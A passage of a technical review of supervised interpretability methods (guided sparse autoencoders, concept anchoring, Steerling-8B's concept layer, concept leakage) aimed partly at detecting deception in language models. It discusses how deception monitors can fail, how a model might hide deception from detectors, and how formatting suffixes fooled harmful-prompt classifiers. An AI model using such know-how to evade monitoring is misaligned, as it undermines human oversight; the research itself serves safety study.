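AlignSAE learns a general dictionary first and adds the labels later. In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) reverse the order for two image classifiers. They first train an encoder to predict whether each concept is in the image and where, using labels from a vision-language model and a segmentation model. They then freeze this encoder and train a decoder to rebuild the classifier's activations from its predictions. Finally, they train 36 free units to reconstruct what is left over. Only this training order separates the free units from the labelled ones, as no penalty keeps them apart.

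When only facial features were labelled, the labelled part reconstructed faces better than backgrounds. The background error was 1.40 to 1.47 times the face error at three shallow layers of ResNet-18, compared with 0.98 to 1.02 for a method whose labels gave no locations. As a causal test, Ding and colleagues edited the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" in photographs of people whose gender the classifier had got wrong. They raised the scores for men and lowered them for women, rebuilt the activations and passed these to the remaining layers. This corrected many of the predictions.

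It is less clear that the classifier uses beards. Nearly everyone with a beard in the training photographs is a man, so a decoder that reconstructs activations from a beard score will be more accurate if it also adds other features that male faces share. Editing the score then changes those features too. Ding and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that inaccurate labels "risk imposing misaligned interpretations onto the target model". Their method also needs concepts that have a location in the image, and deception has no obvious equivalent of a segmentation mask.

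A third design starts by checking which concepts the dictionary already has. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The SAE covered 96 per cent of a small list of visual concepts, but only 73 and 55 per cent of two larger lists related to its training images. The researchers scored every latent for interpretability and steering, kept roughly the best 30,000, and added labelled latents only for missing concepts. The labels came from a smaller CLIP model, so nobody had to annotate images.

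To test steering, they set one latent to a high value and the others to zero, then passed the result to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They prompted LLaVA to describe this input in one word and scored the similarity between that word and the latent's concept.

| Latents | Interpretability | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| All original latents | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Discarded | 0.084 | 0.144 |
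| Kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added with labels | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Kept and added | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Across three models, Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains of 32.1 per cent in interpretability and 14.5 per cent in steering. In the table, however, the kept latents alone score slightly higher on steering than the final dictionary, so the whole steering gain comes from discarding poor latents. The added latents score best on interpretability, but that score measures agreement with CLIP, and their labels also came from a CLIP model.

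This order of work is still attractive for safety. If a deception latent forms without labels, the analyst can use it instead of imposing one. If none forms, the dictionary may have been too small or the model may have no such feature, and the analyst cannot find out which by adding a labelled latent.

In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) drop the free latents. They work with the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, which first turns a prompt into a long vector. They wrote about 1,500 prompts from a fixed list of attributes, such as blond hair, a gun or a boat. Each attribute has ten coefficients, which are zero for prompts without the attribute and take the same learned values in every prompt with it. They fit these values and the decoder without using an encoder or a sparsity penalty.

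The ten values are the same for every prompt, so each attribute always adds one fixed vector uₖ, and the reconstruction of a prompt is the sum of uₖ over its attributes. This is a linear regression of the prompt vectors on labels of 0 and 1. Using more than one coefficient per attribute therefore adds nothing, although El Harzli and colleagues suggest increasing the number to separate attributes more finely. Unlike difference in means, the regression can keep blond hair out of the gun vector even if the two attributes often occur together, as can a factorization with several components.

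To test for a causal effect, El Harzli and colleagues replaced the vector for brown hair with the one for blond hair and generated images. The hair changed correctly in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, including in combinations absent from training. Other parts of the image sometimes changed too, and they concede that hair colour may be an easy case. Without an encoder, the method also cannot detect an attribute in a new prompt, so it would not work for monitoring.

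### How the losses can move a latent away from the model

The answer-prediction loss in AlignSAE rewards information that helps the extra network, whether or not the language model uses it. The network for universities must distinguish 341 university names from a single number, so the loss favours spreading them out along one scale, which GPT-2 has no evident use for. The latents seem to have learned little of this scale. The revised paper lists a final loss of 3.41, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 3 per cent for the correct token, though the earlier version reported 91.2 per cent accuracy for the same kind of network. For refusal, a network that predicts whether the model will refuse could do well from the topic of the request alone, and training would then make the refusal latent encode the topic.

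Kulkarni and colleagues improved steering by 2.9 per cent with a different loss, which requires the labelled encoder to recover the right concepts from the SAE's own reconstruction. This trains the decoder to produce reconstructions from which the encoder can recover those concepts, but the loss does not involve the layers after the SAE.

Decorrelation can change the directions even when the labels are perfect. Suppose that half of all texts involve deception (D = 1) and half involve secrecy (S = 1), and that secrecy occurs in 80 per cent of the deceptive texts and 20 per cent of the others. The model represents the two separately, adding D·d + S·s to its activation. A faithful dictionary would have a reserved latent with coefficient D and direction d, and a free latent with coefficient S and direction s. Their covariance is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, which the loss penalises. But the same activation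 can also be written as

D·(d + 0.6s) + (S − 0.6D + 0.6)·s − 0.6s.

The last term is constant and goes into the decoder's bias. Reconstruction is still exact, and the covariance is now zero. The reserved direction has become a mixture of deception and secrecy. The free latent no longer stands for secrecy, since it has a coefficient of 0.6 on texts with neither property.

The faithful version has a lower sparsity loss, because its average free coefficient is 0.5, compared with 0.8 in the other version. But the sparsity loss is averaged over all 10,000 free latents, so with AlignSAE's weights it is only about 0.00000003 higher in the other version, while the decorrelation loss is about 0.0002 lower. The mixture is only a risk, because training might instead lower the covariance by shrinking the free coefficients and lengthening their directions, which would leave the meanings unchanged.

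The example also suggests a second explanation for why swap success fell from 0.85 to 0.05 without decorrelation. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to leakage of information about the relation into the free latents. But if decorrelation collects everything that goes along with a relation into one direction, that direction will steer better whether or not the model has a single variable for the relation.

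### The objection that a reserved latent is only a probe

A probe is a classifier trained on activations to predict a label. The binding loss trains the reserved latent as a probe, except that the latent's coefficient cannot be negative. The SAE's decoder adds a direction for steering, but if the reserved latent matches the label and is uncorrelated with the free latents, that direction is the difference in means, as in seeded factorization with coefficients fixed to the labels. In the example above, the average activation on deceptive texts minus the average on the others is d + 0.6s, the same mixture that decorrelation produced. So if the binding and decorrelation losses both succeed completely, the analyst gets a probe and a difference in means, both of which can be computed without training a dictionary.

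Those simple methods are hard to beat when the concept is known. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review two large comparisons. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, on either the activations of Gemma 2 9B or the latents of an SAE. The classifiers trained on latents did no better, even with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. In the other, AxBench, Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B. Four baselines, including logistic regression on activations and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning also steered the model better than the SAE. Difference in means had a similar lead in the language-steering benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, although semi-nonnegative factorization often matched or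 beat it on concepts that unsupervised methods had already found.

These results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to deprioritize SAE research. Peng and colleagues point out that a reconstruction cannot contain more information about a concept than the original activation, so a classifier on latents starts at a disadvantage.

All of these comparisons are with SAEs trained without labels, so they do not settle whether a reserved latent is better than a probe trained on the same labels. Yang and colleagues made one such comparison, on the task with two relations. They trained a linear probe that identified the relation almost perfectly, then subtracted its weights for the original relation from the activation and added those for the new one. AlignSAE produced more successful swaps, but its best success rate was only 7.86 per cent. A probe's weights are also a weak baseline, because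 they are trained to separate classes and not to resemble anything the model writes to its activations. Difference in means would be a stronger baseline, but the paper does not include it in this comparison.

### What the free latents can add

Peng and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the negative results. In both comparisons, the researchers named the concept at the start. SAEs have done well when researchers were searching for an unknown concept, such as what makes readers click on a headline or what a model represents after writing the first line of a rhyming couplet. In the couplet, a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that ends with that word. Nobody would have trained a probe for "rabbit" at that point without a reason to suspect it.

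An unreliable latent also does less harm in this kind of work. If a latent suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, a researcher can check by labelling the headlines directly, and then no longer needs the latent. A monitor that depends on the latent, by contrast, would miss every case the latent misses. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may not reassure someone who cares mainly about known concepts, and they cite newer work in which SAEs do better on known concepts too.

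Deception belongs on both sides of this division, because the analyst can name it and label examples but does not know what else in the model goes along with the label. A dictionary trained on the same activations can help the analyst find out, which a probe alone cannot do. For example, in preliminary work at Anthropic, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons, using either raw activations or the latents of SAEs whose training text contained extra biology. They reserved no latent for harm and used the labels only to train the classifiers.

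The latents classified prompts about as well as the raw activations, slightly better on some synthetic test sets and slightly worse on prompts written by people. They had a clearer advantage on prompts translated into other languages or encodings, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.90 for the raw activations. One latent that the classifier weighted strongly towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit or italics for headers. In the synthetic data, harmless prompts contained such instructions more often than harmful ones.

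Bricken and colleagues then added three suffixes of this kind to 300 harmful prompts. Both classifiers, including the one trained on raw activations, rated almost all of these prompts harmless. The raw-activation classifier had learned the same confound, but its weights did not show this in a readable form. When the researchers searched for weaknesses using the raw activations with the largest weights, they found phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which fooled the classifiers far less often than the suffixes did.

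The best argument for training a dictionary around a labelled concept is that the free latents can reveal what else varies with the label, though they do not reveal everything. In the same study, a classifier trained only on the SAE's reconstruction error did about as well as one trained on the latents, so a lot of information about harm lay outside the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the sparsity penalty shrank the coefficients and so left a trace of every latent in the error.

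The decorrelation loss works against this use of the free latents. The formatting latent was informative because it correlated with the label, and AlignSAE penalises that correlation. Training would tend to move the formatting signal into the reserved latent for harm, where an analyst could no longer see it separately. An analyst can avoid this problem because AlignSAE's first phase produces a complete dictionary before any labels affect it. They can save a copy of that dictionary, look for latents that vary with the label, and test the reserved latent on examples where those latents and the label disagree.

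## Giving concepts a fixed place while the model itself is trained

Every method so far leaves the language model unchanged. Even training a reserved latent changes only the SAE. A developer who is still training the model can instead add the guidance to the model's own loss, so that training changes the model until it represents the concept where she wants it.

When an analyst labels a component of a frozen model "deception", she is making a claim about something the model already contained, and the claim may be false. Guidance during the model's own training can make the claim true. Even then, the model may not base its decisions on the chosen direction, and it may also represent deception somewhere else. A developer who trains a model to put deception on its first coordinate and then finds it there also learns nothing about how models trained without that guidance, such as Claude or Llama,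 represent deception.

*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a post about one such method, gives two reasons to shape the model anyway. First, networks become harder to reshape after early training, so an analyst who waits may find a concept mixed with others or split up. Second, only a small fraction of the concepts in a large model are relevant to safety, so a developer could reserve places for those and leave the rest of the space alone.

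### Anchoring the colour red

*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) tests this on a very small autoencoder for colours. Here the autoencoder is the model itself, not a tool for studying another model. Its encoder turns the red, green and blue values of a colour into a vector z of four or five numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the colour from that vector. The target concept is red.

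The network first scales every activation to length 1, ẑ = z/‖z‖. All colours then lie on a sphere, only the direction of an activation carries information, and the dot product of two activations is their cosine similarity.

Without further pressure, the colours could crowd into a small part of the sphere. A separation loss therefore averages

(ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰

over all pairs in a batch. The high exponent limits the penalty to near-duplicates. A pair with cosine similarity 0.99 contributes 0.37, while a pair with similarity 0.9 contributes only 0.00003.

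An attraction loss then pulls examples with the label "red" towards a direction v chosen in advance, here (1, 0, 0, 0):

1 − ẑ · v.

Examples without the label contribute nothing to this loss. The labels are rare and noisy by design. Each time a colour comes up in training, it gets the label with probability

0.08 · [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸,

where r, g and b run from 0 to 1. This is 8 per cent for pure red, 0.8 per cent for an orange with half as much green as red, and zero for white. On average, 83 of the 96,064 training examples had the label.

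That is less than 0.1 per cent, but the task was easier than this proportion suggests, because the training examples are repeated draws from a grid of 512 colours. Pure red is drawn about 190 times and receives roughly 15 of the labels, and most of the other labels go to a few neighbouring colours. A target concept in text would be far more varied.

### Suppressing red and deleting it

Because the developer chose v, nobody has to search for the red direction after training. Fraser and Wielopolski tested two ways of using it. Suppression subtracts the component along v from an activation while the model runs,

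ẑ′ = ẑ − (ẑ · v)v.

For pure red, almost nothing is left, so the decoder's output depends almost entirely on its biases. A medium grey output would give a squared error of 0.25, averaged over the three colour channels. The measured error was 0.28.

Weight removal permanently sets to zero all the weights that write to the first coordinate or read from it. The network still rescales what remains to length 1, so the tiny remainder of a red activation points in a roughly arbitrary direction. A random output colour would give an average error of 1/3.

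When training used attraction alone, deleting the weights for red's coordinate also destroyed cyan, because the model had placed cyan, the opposite of red, at the negative end of that coordinate. Fraser and Wielopolski therefore added two repulsion losses that force the model to place cyan elsewhere. One penalises any use of the first coordinate (ẑ₁²), and the other penalises representations that point towards −v. Both apply to every example and need no labels.

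The table gives the added reconstruction error for red and cyan. Fraser and Wielopolski also used R² to measure how well a colour's similarity to red predicts its error after the intervention. An R² of 1 means a perfect prediction.

| | Attraction only | Attraction and repulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression, red | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Suppression, cyan | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Suppression, R² | 0.99 | 0.98 |
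| Weight removal, red | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Weight removal, cyan | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Weight removal, R² | 0.37 | 0.98 |

Lime, purple, black, grey and white stayed at 0.00 throughout. The model that produced the 0.99 also had a second constraint, which used about 108 more labels to keep vivid colours in the first two dimensions. This constraint does not seem to matter much for suppression. In a model with only the red anchor, suppression added 0.23 to the error for red and nothing to the error for the other colours tested.

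Some of the contrast between 0.99 and 0.37 comes from the interventions rather than the geometry. According to the paper's appendix, suppression acts only on activations that point towards red, so it spares cyan by design, whereas weight removal acts on both ends of the coordinate. The improvement from 0.37 to 0.98 does not isolate the effect of repulsion, because the second model had an extra dimension and more layers, and the researchers picked it from 60 training runs for its selectivity. Across all 60 runs, the average R² for weight removal was 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Suppression with attraction only was more consistent, at 0.95 ± 0.02. The disappearance of the damage to cyan is still convincing, because that is what repulsion should achieve.

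None of this worked with fixed loss weights, so Fraser and Wielopolski raised and lowered them on a schedule, which they tuned by watching the sphere rearrange itself during training. In the repulsion runs, they first cleared the red coordinate and then let attraction dominate. Tuning by eye is practical with four dimensions and one concept, but it is hard to see how anyone would do it in a language model.

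All of the paper's experiments use colours. Fraser and Wielopolski name transformers, the architecture of current language models, as the next step, ideally at the size of GPT-2. In the autoencoder, everything the decoder learns about a colour passes through the anchored layer. A transformer has many layers and a residual stream that carries information past each of them. They ask whether the model would therefore route the concept around the constraint. They also expect text to need a larger share of labelled examples, and they do not know how many anchors a model can have before its performance suffers.

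### A language model with a concept layer

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has trained a full language model with named concepts inside it, though with a different design and far more labels. The company trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 1.35 trillion tokens and announced it in February in *Steerling-8B* (2026). It is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

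The labels come from an automated pipeline, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The pipeline extracts hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merges them into about 33,000 concepts. A separate annotation model then marks which concepts occur in each short chunk of text. The team labelled more than a trillion tokens this way.

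The concept layer sits between the last layer of the transformer and the output. It writes the final hidden state h as

h = k + u + ε, with k = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ.

Here k is the sum of the named concepts present, each with a coefficient kᵢ and a learned direction Kᵢ. The vector u is a similar sum over about 100,000 discovered concepts, which have no labels, and ε is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the logit of a token y splits into three parts:

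ℓ_y = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y,

where W_y is the output layer's vector for y. If "chemistry" has a coefficient of 2 and its direction has a dot product of 1.5 with the vector for "acid", then chemistry adds exactly 3 to the logit of "acid". An analyst can read off this contribution without running an experiment.

Training adds three losses to the usual one for predicting text:

- The concept loss compares the named concepts that the layer detects in a chunk with the chunk's labels.
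- The reconstruction loss is ‖u − (h − k*)‖², where k* is the sum of named directions according to the labels. It trains the discovered concepts to account for everything that the labelled ones do not.
- The independence loss penalises covariance between k and u over a batch.

The last two losses update only the part of the network that computes u. They train it to describe the model's hidden state, much as an SAE would, while the concept loss and the text loss shape the model. Unlike AlignSAE's decorrelation loss, the independence loss treats the named part as fixed, so it cannot directly pull secrecy into the direction for deception.

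### How much the concepts carry

To measure how much predictions depend on the concept layer, Madsen and colleagues take the absolute size of each of the three parts of a logit and compute the combined share of k and u. For Steerling-8B, this share is 87.6 per cent, and the residual makes up the other 12.4 per cent. An earlier Guide Labs post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, says that the layer "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", which is too strong even by this measure.

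The measure can also overstate the concepts' influence. It counts the named concepts together with the discovered ones, which nobody named in advance, so a high share does not mean that the named concepts contribute most. Because it uses absolute values, it also counts contributions that cancel. If the named concepts add 4 to a logit, the discovered ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the concept layer's share is 8/9, or 89 per cent, although the whole net effect comes from the residual. For the same reason, a part that raises every token's logit equally counts towards the share although it changes no probability.

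The concept loss on held-out text was 0.002, but a low loss is easy to reach because nearly all of the 33,000 concepts are absent from any given chunk. If the loss is an average over concepts and a chunk contains about ten of them, a detector that ignored the text and always reported the average frequency would score about 0.003. The tokens that the directions promote are more informative. Madsen and colleagues listed the tokens that each named direction raises most and had a language model rate how well they fit the concept's name, from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.77. No loss trained this match directly, so it is some evidence that the names also describe how the directions affect the output.

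These measures improved with scale in smaller models. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the named and discovered parts were further apart in larger models, and that more training data brought the directions closer to their human names.

### What the constraint costs

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This shows that such a model can be useful, but not how much the concept layer lowers its score, because the models also differ in data, architecture and training time.

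To estimate how much the concept layer raises the loss, they trained smaller models with and without it and fitted curves to the results. Guide Labs calls the effect a fixed tax, but the fits do not really settle this. For ordinary next-token models, the fitted loss with unlimited computing power is 1.86 without the layer and 1.19 with it. Taken literally, this means the model with the layer would eventually reach a much lower loss. Madsen and colleagues attribute the steep improvement to the smallest models, where the concept layer is disproportionately large. It makes up 89 per cent of all parameters in a model of 10 million and about 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. The curves may therefore mostly reflect the layer's shrinking share of the parameters. Comparing Steerling-8B with the same model trained on the same data without the layer would measure the layer's effect directly.

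### Steering with the named directions

The company's post *Steering Interpretable Language Models* demonstrates three uses of the named concepts in a base model. Adding a concept steers the text generated from a neutral prompt toward a chosen subject, suppressing one keeps a subject out of the text, and adding several combines them.

To add a concept c, the developer scales its direction to length 1 and adds a multiple of it to the hidden state at every masked position, from some layer onwards, choosing the multiple for each concept so that all concepts raise their most favoured token by the same amount. To suppress c, the developer subtracts the direction in the same way, then lowers the logits directly. Simple subtraction also raises the probability of tokens that the concept makes less likely. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated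 tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They now lower the tokens that the concept promotes and leave the rest unchanged.

Madsen and colleagues consider Kᵢ better for steering than a difference in means because it is one of the model's own parameters rather than an estimate made afterwards. This holds at the concept layer, but the method also adds Kᵢ in earlier layers, where the losses don't require it to represent the same concept. Also, adding a direction that raises the logits of chemistry words will produce text about chemistry, whatever role that direction plays in the model's reasoning. Successful steering is therefore good evidence of control over subject matter, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses the concept to make decisions.

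The difference matters a lot for safety. Guide Labs suggests that concept-level steering could replace thousands of safety training examples. Suppressing a concept for explosives may well keep a model from writing about explosives, but suppressing "deception" makes words associated with deception less likely, and a lie need not contain any of those words.

### The objection to training on interpretability signals

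A forum post with the same title as the release, *Steerling-8B*, calls the concept loss an obvious example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the signals that people use to inspect it. A reading of a model's internal state becomes less informative once a loss rewards that reading. The post warns that Steerling could appear interpretable while its labelled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

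How serious this is depends on which readings the loss rewards. If a developer penalised a model whenever a deception detector fired, the model could lower the penalty by deceiving less or by representing deception somewhere the detector does not measure. By contrast, Steerling's concept loss rewards a high coefficient when the text has the label, and the attraction loss in Sparse Concept Anchoring rewards the model for placing a red example where the developer can see it, so neither loss rewards hiding a labelled concept. The danger would return if a developer later used the readings as a training target, for instance by rewarding answers with a low deception coefficient.

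Another defence of Steerling is that its named concepts contribute exact amounts to the logits, so it is wrong to say they have no effect. But this exactness is easy to get, because any vector equals a sum of chosen directions plus a remainder, and a linear output layer splits the logits accordingly. An ordinary SAE on the last layer would give an equally exact account if we added its reconstruction error as a third term. The split is also exact whatever the coefficients mean. The text loss can push a coefficient to carry useful information beyond its label, a problem called concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues try to limit it by replacing the predicted named concepts with the labelled ones during part of training.

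The concept layer also decomposes the hidden state very late, after the transformer has finished its work on the current token. Suppose a middle layer detects a dangerous request and this leads the model to refuse, with a strong "polite apology" concept at the last layer producing the word "Sorry". The concept layer would correctly attribute the word to the apology concept, but the reason for the refusal is in earlier layers, where no loss requires the model to use named concepts. The coefficients do not feed into later computation either, because the model fills in the next tokens from the text so far, not from these coefficients.

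Deception is also hard to label, because the labels come from the text alone and a successful lie reads like a sincere statement. As with the latents of Claude 3 Sonnet, a coefficient trained on such labels may respond only to text about deception and stay at zero while the model lies.

Sparse Concept Anchoring can answer the objection differently, since attraction never penalises the model for representing red. The repulsion losses do, though, because they apply to every example, including red ones without a label. We can estimate the effect by ignoring the other losses. Let c be the alignment of pure red with its reserved direction, and let a and b be the weights of attraction and of the penalty on ẑ₁². Pure red has a label 8 per cent of the time, so its average loss is

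0.08a(1 − c) + bc²,

which is smallest at c = 0.04a/b. With equal weights, red would barely use its own direction, and full alignment requires a to be at least 25 times b. This may be one reason why Fraser and Wielopolski had to reduce the repulsion to almost nothing halfway through training.

In a language model, the share of labelled cases would probably be much smaller. If one deceptive passage in a thousand had a label, attraction would need 2,000 times the weight of repulsion. Below that ratio, the losses would push unlabelled deception away from the direction the developer reserved for it. Unlike the colour autoencoder, a transformer has plenty of room to represent deception elsewhere.

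## How labels can create components the model does not use

A component can predict its label on new examples and still have no effect on what the model does. Computing the coefficients without labels reveals whether a component is empty, but the components in this section can pass that check because the activations do contain information that correlates with the label.

### Readable and used

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case. A copy of a language model has one extra neuron in a layer, with the value −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the copy produces the same output as the original on every input. But a probe for gender would find the neuron immediately, and so would a reserved latent. The reconstruction term does not help because, as in Lamsiyah and colleagues'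 example with three coordinates, the dictionary has to reconstruct the neuron whether or not the model uses it.

Nobody adds such neurons to real models, but real models carry information they need for one purpose and not another. After "The man next to the counter", a model needs to know whether the subject is singular or plural to choose between "is" and "are". It needs the subject's gender only if it later has to write "he" or "she". Gender may therefore be readable at the verb without affecting the choice of verb, so an analyst has to say which behaviour a component is supposed to explain.

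*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Huang and colleagues of neurons in GPT-2 XL for which GPT-4 had written explanations. Some activations correlated strongly with a concept but had little or no effect on the model's predictions in tasks that use the concept. AlignSAE's reserved latents may be similar, since they identified relations in checkpoints that could not yet answer new questions. Guided factorizations have the same problem, because label terms and binding losses reward only the prediction of the label.

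### Extra information in a labelled coefficient

Concept leakage occurs when a coefficient carries information beyond what its label describes. The best evidence on it comes from concept bottleneck models, which score each named concept and then predict the final answer from the scores. A bird classifier, for example, might score "black wings" and "medium size" and use those scores to predict the species. Developers often train both steps together, minimising a weighted sum of the concept and answer errors. This encourages leakage, because extra information in the scores can improve the answer.

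*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) traces work on the problem to two papers from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues found that accurate concept scores did not always depend on the pixels showing the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous scores can carry information about other concepts or the answer.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines two kinds of leakage in terms of mutual information. For example, suppose that two concepts are independent, that each is true half of the time, and that the correct answer is "yes" when at least one is true. The true value of the first concept gives 0.31 bits of information about the answer. Now suppose a trained model scores the first concept 0.9 when it is true, 0.4 when only the second concept is true, and 0.1 when neither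 is. Rounding the score always gives the right value for the first concept. But the unrounded score determines the answer completely, so it gives 0.81 bits. The extra 0.5 bits are concepts-task leakage. The score also gives 0.5 bits about the second concept, which is interconcept leakage because the first concept's true value gives none.

Parisini and colleagues trained models on a task of this form. When they gave the concept labels a weight of only 0.01, the scores for the first concept were distributed more like the answer than like the concept. They list the main causes as too little weight on the labels, an incomplete list of concepts, scores that can hold too much information, and a final predictor of the wrong form.

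*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both kinds of leakage for four designs, each trained once. They include concept embedding models (CEMs), which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, and two other variants, ProbCBM and ECBM.

| Kind of leakage | Ordinary bottleneck | CEM | ProbCBM | ECBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts-task | 0.0523 | 0.0982 | 0.1084 | 0.0017 |
| Interconcept | 0.0124 | 0.0240 | 0.0414 | 0.0000 |

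ECBM's concept scores leak almost no hidden information because the model predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. This also means the scores do not explain the answer, so low leakage alone is poor evidence of faithfulness.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. If the list of concepts for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model without leakage has to do badly on reptiles. Leaked information does little harm if the model still gives the right answer when a person corrects its concept scores, and training can reward this directly. This is a reasonable defence of leakage in a classifier that has to perform well, but it does not help an analyst who wants to use a deception coefficient as evidence, because a high coefficient might come from the leaked information.

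A guided dictionary doesn't predict a final answer unless its designer adds that task, as AlignSAE does with its answer-prediction loss. The reconstruction term can also cause leakage. Suppose longer deceptive texts have activations further along the deception latent's direction. A coefficient that grows with length then reconstructs these activations better than one that is the same for every deceptive text, and the analyst might mistake length for the seriousness of the lie.

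*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) checks for this with fairly little compute. It trains one classifier to predict the answer from the true concept labels and another to predict it from the predicted concept scores, starting with the concepts least correlated with the answer. If the scores predict the answer better than the labels do, the scores leak information that the labels don't contain. An analyst could run the same test on reserved latents, using text length or topic as the answer.

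### Concept lists that do not fit

Even if every label is accurate and no coefficient leaks, the list of concepts can be wrong for the task. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and knows two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the Earth's surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other, but diving into the ocean brings the traveller closer to both. The two concepts then seem to contradict each other because the traveller lacks the concept of depth.

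Three concepts are frustrated when the product of their pairwise similarities is negative. In the example, the two distances are negatively correlated, and depth is negatively correlated with both. To measure frustration in activations, the researchers train a small classifier for the task and compute the similarity of a labelled direction q and an SAE direction d as

qᵀFd / √(qᵀFq · dᵀFd), where F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ.

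Here p is the classifier's predicted probability, g is the gradient of its logit, and the average covers examples near the decision boundary. A difference counts only if it would change the classifier's prediction.

A hidden concept can also make the known ones less useful. For artificial data, the researchers derive the best accuracy that the known concepts allow. In the simplest case, with one known and one hidden concept that matter equally, and with the known concept's variance and the remaining uncertainty both equal to 1, it is

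1/2 + (1/π) · arctan|1 + b|,

where b is the covariance of the two concepts. This gives 75 per cent when they are unrelated, 81 per cent at b = 0.5 and 65 per cent at b = −0.5. In 600 artificial data sets, frustration lowered the accuracy of concept bottleneck models, while an ordinary classifier did about as well with frustrated concepts as with concepts that reinforced one another.

The researchers also tested sarcasm detection on 28,000 news headlines. In these headlines, positive and negative sentiment are negatively correlated with each other, but sentiment intensity is positively correlated with both. The frustration between positive and negative sentiment fell when the researchers added intensity to the labelled concepts. The same happened when they added a wing pattern in a task that separates gulls from terns. The statistical evidence is weak, with p = 0.0488 from ten cross-validation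 folds that share most of their training data.

The measure also depends heavily on the small classifier. If that classifier were linear, g would be the same everywhere, every similarity would be exactly 1 or −1, and no three concepts could be frustrated. The researchers trained the classifier on frozen activations, so the measure shows which concepts help classify sarcasm, not which ones the underlying language model uses.

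The result still matters when choosing labels for a guided dictionary. An analyst might label "deceptive" and "cooperative" as opposites, then find that both are high when a user asks the model to play a liar in a story. A strict bottleneck has no spare latent for role-play, but a free latent could represent it unless a decorrelation loss suppresses it.

### A direction that joins two others

The failure described so far is that changing a component could have no effect on the model. A method can guard against this by training a direction to have an effect, but that training can introduce a different failure.

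Suppose a model's state has two coordinates, (g, n), where g represents the subject's gender and n its grammatical number. The model writes a plural verb if n is positive and a singular verb if n is negative, and it never uses g. The base sentence is "The man next to the counter", with state (−1, −0.5), and the source sentence is "The woman next to the counter", with state (1, −0.5). An interchange intervention runs the model on the base sentence but replaces all or part of its state with the corresponding values from the source sentence.

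Let v be the unit vector (1, 1)/√2. The source minus the base is (2, 0), and its component along v has length √2. Swapping only this component therefore adds √2 · v = (1, 1) to the base:

| Part of the state taken from the source | New state | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | (1, −0.5) | singular |
| Only g | (1, −0.5) | singular |
| Only n | (−1, −0.5) | singular |
| The component along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 0.5) | plural |

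In the last row, the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". An analyst who saw only that row would conclude that the model's verb depends on the subject's gender. But n produced the effect, and g contributed only the difference between the two sentences.

Such a direction is easy to find. For a direction at angle θ from the g axis, the swap changes n by 2 · cos θ · sin θ = sin 2θ. The verb flips if this exceeds 0.5, which is true for every angle between 15° and 75°. Swapping along either pure direction does not change the verb, so a search that rewards a changed verb will move towards a mixture of the two.

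Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches in this way. The analyst first writes a short algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as "if the subject is feminine, use a plural verb". DAS then adjusts a direction by gradient descent until swaps along it produce the outputs the algorithm would give. A high success rate is supposed to show that the model implements the algorithm, a relationship called causal abstraction.

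### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, first described this problem for the neurons inside an MLP. In GPT-2 small, the output matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so its null space, the set of directions that have no effect on the MLP's output, has at least 2,304 dimensions. The illusory direction in the paper is the sum of two perpendicular directions. The "disconnected" direction lies in the null space, and the activation along it differs between the two inputs. The "dormant" direction could change the output, but the activation along it is the same for both inputs.

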